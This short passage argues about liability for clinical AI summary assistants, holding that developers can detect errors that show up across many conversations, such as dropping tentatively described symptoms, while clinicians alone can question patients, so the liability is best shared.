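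The provider groups have a strong case that developers should be liable for errors that show up only across many conversations. A developer can test an assistant on thousands of conversations and learn that it tends to drop symptoms patients describe tentatively, while a doctor who sees one summary at a time can't detect that pattern. But only the clinician can ask the patient about a symptom. Clinicians would have less reason to ask if developers carried all the liability, and putting it all on clinicians would leave developers with less reason to measure how often their summaries mislead readers.
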